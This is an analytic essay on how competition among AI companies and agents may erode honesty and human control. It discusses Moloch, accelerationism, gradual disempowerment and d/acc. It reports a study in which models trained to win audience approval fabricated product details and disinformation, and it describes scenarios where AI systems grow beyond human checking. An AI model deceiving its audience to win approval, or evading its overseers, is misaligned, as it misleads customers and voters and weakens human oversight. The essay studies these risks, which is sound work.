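When fitness depends on what rivals do, even mean fitness can fall. Suppose many shops play the sellers' game against randomly chosen rivals, with no penalty for exaggerating, and more successful shops attract more imitators. An exaggerating shop earns 1 more than an honest shop against the same rival, so exaggeration spreads. Average earnings are 2 plus the fraction of shops that are honest, so they fall from 3 towards 2 as honest shops disappear. Verdon's argument holds only if competition rewards strategies that also benefit others, which depends on the rules of the game.

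### From what spreads to what is good

Even if the universe did favour civilisations that capture more energy, it wouldn't follow that people should help. In the eighteenth century the philosopher David Hume observed that writers move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. In a comment, a reader of Verdon and bayeslord's notes made a similar objection by imagining a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her body to nourish new life.

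Verdon also has trouble explaining why progress needs people's help. He said on Manifold that progress is inevitable, but he also fears that a world government could stifle it. If people can stop progress, the laws of physics don't guarantee it, and people need some other reason to choose it.

"Accelerate or die" might supply that reason, if Verdon means it as advice to people who already want to survive. Such advice doesn't depend on any claim about what the universe favours. But people usually want particular things to survive, such as their children, their language or the human species. Verdon expects some successful minds to be wholly synthetic, so someone who cares about human descendants could accept his forecast and still have good reason to slow down.

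He replies that the usual alternative, pursuing pleasure, is worse. He regards pleasure as only a noisy signal of people's chances of persisting, and pursuing it can leave them with slot machines, drugs and endless short videos. He would rather pursue persistence itself, which he thinks physics can measure objectively.

He has a point about slot machines, and many philosophers who deny that pleasure is the only good would agree. But even if pain evolved as a warning, it can matter for other reasons. A dying patient's pain may no longer help the patient survive, but doctors still have good reason to relieve it. Verdon speaks of avoiding needless suffering, although he also said on Manifold that suffering is not "an objective thing" from a physics standpoint.

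Captured energy, like pleasure, can be a misleading measure of good outcomes. An economy of AI agents that captured ever more energy but fed almost nobody would score well on Verdon's measure, just as playing a slot machine can score well when the measure is pleasure.

His measures can also conflict, and physics doesn't determine which one to maximise. A bacterial spore can persist for many years while using almost no energy. Late in the interview, Verdon called a civilisation's total intelligence "the ultimate good", and calculated it as power multiplied by intelligence per watt. A civilisation that halved its power use and made its computers four times as efficient would double its intelligence by this formula, while moving down the Kardashev scale.

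### Would "zombies" lose?

One worry about synthetic minds is that they might do everything intelligent beings do without experiencing anything. Philosophers call such beings zombies. Verdon and bayeslord write in their notes that this need not worry us because zombies would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" against conscious minds. They suggest that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain threshold, much as water freezes below a certain temperature.

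England is more cautious. According to Nautilus' *How do you say life in physics* (2016), he avoids the word "consciousness" because he finds it too loaded.

Competition rewards what a system does and how efficiently it does it. If a zombie behaves exactly like a conscious AI and uses the same amount of energy, customers and rivals can't tell them apart, and the zombie has no disadvantage. If consciousness takes extra energy and doesn't improve performance, the zombie wins. For Verdon and bayeslord to be right, consciousness has to give AI systems a useful ability that they couldn't get as efficiently without it.

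Competition might favour conscious AIs. Consciousness evolved in animals, which is some evidence that it is useful to them. But it could also be a by-product, like the sound of a heartbeat, and engineers may build intelligence in ways that evolution never tried. The notes suggest instead that consciousness comes automatically with enough intelligence, but they offer no evidence for such a threshold. If it exists, all highly intelligent AIs would be conscious, with or without competition.

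Much of Verdon's optimism depends on this claim. He and bayeslord write of carrying "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to the stars, so they presumably want someone there to experience it. If zombies can compete, a civilisation could capture the energy of a whole galaxy and contain nobody who enjoyed it, yet score the same on the Kardashev scale as one full of happy people.

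## Can competition among AIs destroy what people value?

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist, argued that intense competition makes people trade away everything that doesn't help them win, because anyone who refuses falls behind. Alexander took the name Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, which uses the biblical god of child sacrifice as a symbol of modern civilisation.

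### How the trap works

One of Alexander's examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each owned by a different person. A farm can earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month to run.

If every farm runs its filter, each earns $700. The first owner to unplug the filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to the extra pollution, and so earns $999. The other 999 farms lose $1 each. Every owner has the same reason to unplug. Once more than 300 have unplugged, even the polluters earn less than $700, and if everyone does, nobody earns anything.

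Alexander gave several reasons why life hasn't already got this bad. Resources are sometimes plentiful, which leaves people free to make art and be kind. Bodies have limits, so a starved worker produces little. Laws and customs stop some races to the bottom. Companies and governments also succeed partly by pleasing people. A coffee plantation, for example, has to grow coffee that customers want and offer wages that workers will accept.

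Technology can remove this last protection. If a robot picks coffee more cheaply, the plantation no longer needs to please its workers. If robots do all the jobs, people with no income besides wages stop mattering as customers too.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the market-friendly blog Nintil, objects that Alexander assumes almost perfect competition and wholly selfish competitors. Real people deal with each other repeatedly, care about their friends and follow social norms. Unlike evolution, they can also anticipate problems. PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com, for example, merged in 2000 because both feared a financial crash more than competition from each other.

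This is a good reply to the claim that humans always fall into such traps, but may be weaker for AI agents. A salesman may refuse to lie to a pensioner even if refusing costs him a commission. If his employer replaces him with an agent, the agent won't have his scruples unless someone builds them in. The owner of a dishonest agent may also be able to relaunch it under a new name within minutes, so its reputation matters less. But developers can train agents to be more honest than the average salesman, and some customers will pay for that.

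### Land's machine

Unlike Andreessen, Nick Land did not expect the techno-capital machine to serve humans. In 1994 he predicted, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future" (quoted in d'Ancona, *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*). In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017; reposted by the blog Obsolete Capitalism, 2017), Land argued that society was losing its ability to make decisions. "Doing anything, at this point, would take too long," he wrote. He also saw no difference between intensifying capitalism and destroying it.

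In an earlier version of his view, Land argued that societies which ignore nature's rules decline, so humans should conform to them. Alexander agreed that a society can become too weak to survive, but he denied that following those rules gives anyone lasting protection. Evolution produced wasps whose young eat living caterpillars from the inside. A process that rewards this does not select for anyone's welfare, and it may later eliminate what it now favours.

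He thought Land had overlooked the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a mind can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. If the thesis is true, competition could produce a brilliant winner that cares about nothing humans care about. This is also a problem for Verdon, who wants to spread intelligence but says much less about what goals it should have.

### From rats to AI systems

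Alexander imagined rats on a crowded island, where those who make art die out because the others spend more time looking for food. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied similar reasoning to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, some way of passing traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions, because companies build many versions, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that sell badly.

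*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's argument, calls a trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. The AI doesn't have to intend this. For example, an AI may help engineers build a more capable successor whose workings they can't understand. Customers buy the successor because it is more capable, and people lose some of their ability to check it.

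Selection doesn't always favour selfishness, though. Dogs descend from wolves, and people bred the ones that were easy to live with. As long as customers choose among AI systems and can tell which are obedient and honest, those traits help a system spread. The danger grows when customers can't tell, or when AI agents do the choosing.

The former professional poker player Liv Boeree is more concerned with the companies that build AI. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, she compared Moloch to a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In a 2023 TED talk, she warned that AI companies racing to release new models could neglect safety. A company that spends three more months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if the staff of both would prefer to test. The race can also harm people outside these companies, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals shut down with the help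 of a rushed model.

### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues examine the protection that Alexander thought technology would remove. Institutions have served people partly because they depended on people's work, attention and consent. The paper argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or a hostile AI.

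A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI companies come to supply nine-tenths of its revenue, it has more reason to please those companies. It can also use AI to replace clerks and police officers who might have refused an unjust order. This could happen even if each AI does exactly what its user asks. The losses can also reinforce each other, because people who have lost their jobs have less money to influence politics.

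Many governments that live on oil revenue are unresponsive to their citizens, which gives some idea of the danger. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it remained one. Voting rights don't depend on a voter's output, and democracies already protect pensioners and children. People may therefore be able to keep their influence if they secure it in law while institutions still need them.

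*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could lead voters to tax AI companies or slow them down well before voters lost their power. The scenarios could happen only if the losses came too gradually, or pressure from foreign rivals was too strong, for such a backlash to succeed.

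### Training AI to win customers

El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) tested whether training AI models to win over an audience makes them less honest. It used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: selling electronics, campaigning for political candidates and writing social media posts about the news.

In the sales task, the model wrote competing pitches from a real product description. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 customers with different biographies, each of whom commented on the pitches and chose one. El and Zou trained the model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The other two tasks worked the same way, with voters and social media users in place of customers. Each task used 1,024 examples for training and another 1,024 for testing.

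After the second kind of training, Llama beat its untrained version in 55.9% of sales contests, 54.9% of election contests and 52.4% of social media contests. Qwen's win rates in the same contests were 50.5%, 53.0% and 57.5%, where 50% would be an even match. GPT-4o then compared the messages with the source material and flagged harmful ones. The table shows the share of messages it flagged before and after this training.

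| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Election disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing, while the source article reported at least 78.

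El and Zou's best-known figures are larger, partly because they are relative increases. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Their summary also pairs gains with harms from different models or training methods. For elections, it reports Llama's gain in votes alongside Qwen's rise in disinformation.

The results only loosely fit the idea of a bargain. With the simpler training, Qwen gained almost nothing in sales, winning 50.1% of contests, yet its misrepresentation rate rose by more than half. Llama did better on social media while spreading less disinformation. Populism is also a doubtful measure of harm, since a populist message can be sincere and accurate.

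Real people preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result. But El and Zou asked participants only which description would make them more likely to buy, so the study didn't test how buyers would react if, for example, a watch case described as silicone turned out not to be. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications, which might reduce the harm.

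Changing the simulated audience also changed the results. When El and Zou described the audience members only by facts such as age, education and income, the models still became more persuasive. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%. Election disinformation did not rise on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

The experiment is good evidence that training for approval can make a model less honest, even when nobody asks it to deceive. It is weaker evidence of a race to the bottom. The models learned from contests between their own messages, so no company was responding to a rival or losing repeat business. El and Zou also found that an outside rule can block some of this training. OpenAI's system rejected their attempt to train one of its models on election messages, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media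 engagement.

### A gardener or a balance of power?

Alexander doubted that ordinary laws and customs could contain Moloch for ever, because a country that restrains its own competition may lose to one that doesn't. His solution was a "Gardener", a good singleton in the form of a superintelligent AI with human values, strong enough to stop destructive competition everywhere.

Accelerationists object, with good reason, that anyone who wants to rule the world will try to control the Gardener or build it first. They add that if its makers give it the wrong values, no rival will be left to correct the mistake. Alexander recognised the danger of tyranny, but thought a ruler with no competitors would at least be free from the pressure to compete. Human monarchs have never had that freedom, because they need generals and courtiers who can replace them. An AI ruler might not need anyone, which would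 make its mistakes even harder to undo.

Verdon prefers his adversarial equilibrium. If one company's AI tries to seize a power grid, other companies' AIs can detect the attempt and defend the grid. This could well prevent domination, as long as the rivals stay close in strength and defence isn't much harder than attack.

But a balance of power doesn't stop a race. The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other, yet the world's stock of nuclear warheads reached about 70,000 in the 1980s. The end of the Cold War and treaties with inspections later helped cut that stock by more than four-fifths. The two countries limited their race without handing power to a world ruler, so Moloch and a Gardener aren't the only choices.

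Shared harms can become more likely as the number of rivals grows. Suppose each AI company has an independent 1% chance a year of releasing something that causes a worldwide disaster. With ten companies, the yearly risk is almost 10%, and with fifty it is about 40%, even if all fifty are equally strong. Rivals might lower these risks by catching each other's mistakes, and a monopoly might grow careless and have a risk well above 1%. Still, Verdon would need to show that this checking outweighs the extra chances of disaster.

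Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, challenged Verdon's trust in markets when they debated on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in 2024. Leahy argued for regulation, while Verdon warned against too much legislation and central control. Verdon's case is strongest when the danger is a human tyrant with an obedient AI. Leahy mainly fears that nobody will be able to control AIs much smarter than humans. If he is right, a balance of power among those AIs may do little for people, who could still be harmed by conflict between them.

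### Buterin's middle position

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, debated Verdon in March 2026. He shares Verdon's distrust of concentrated power and enthusiasm for technology, but he wants to speed up defensive and decentralising technologies first. He proposed this approach, called d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). His examples include vaccines and cleaner indoor air against pandemics, more secure software, and tools that help people judge what they read online.

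Buterin pointed to Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade and have helped it keep a decentralised government. Good defensive technology could do the same for places without mountains. If a city can protect itself cheaply from engineered viruses, it has less need for a powerful ruler to watch every laboratory.

He also doubted that a balance among many AIs would last. Ethereum's developers have worked for years against the advantages of size to keep any one group from dominating the network. Even if every company used the same open-source model, a company with ten times as many chips as another could run ten times as many copies.

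Defence and attack are often hard to tell apart. An AI that finds security flaws helps whoever uses it first, and the knowledge needed to make a vaccine can also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Defence also does little about Kulveit's worry that institutions will gradually stop needing people, since that can happen without anyone attacking them. And it wouldn't stop the agents in the sellers' game from exaggerating unless buyers had tools good enough to catch them.

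In early 2025, Buterin added two proposals that go beyond building defences. He wanted legal liability for AI harms and, if that proved too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies. The approval would cover all of the chips or none, so the bodies couldn't secretly exempt a favoured party from a halt.

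This partly answers the accelerationists' objection, because a power that can only stop everyone at once is less useful to a tyrant than one that can choose winners. Such a power could still be used to threaten or blackmail, and it would work only if almost all makers of advanced chips took part. But it shows that competition can be restrained without a singleton.

### A truce that looks like a cartel

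In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies tried to get out of their race by talking to one another. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together and put more effort into safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The subscribers argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, making paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other subscribers across the United States.

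Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to the companies agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company slowing down on its own. A company that slows down alone may lose its customers, however. The complaint cites a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort. The plaintiffs treat this statement as an early sign of the alleged agreement, but it is also a description of Moloch by people who work at the competing companies.

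The plaintiffs' suspicion is still reasonable. Companies that agree to slow down could save billions on chips while charging the same for subscriptions, and they could use safety as an excuse to keep newcomers out, as Andreessen feared. Pricing agents similarly learned to avoid price wars, and their customers paid higher prices. Nintil's reply to Alexander even praised some cartels as a way for rivals to stop destroying each other.

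A slowdown would look less like a cartel if the companies agreed only on safety tests, published the terms, let outsiders check compliance and stayed free to compete on price. Government approval would help too. Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations, whereas Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies seeking an exemption or asking for regulation. But Fortune reports that President Trump had already rejected calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".
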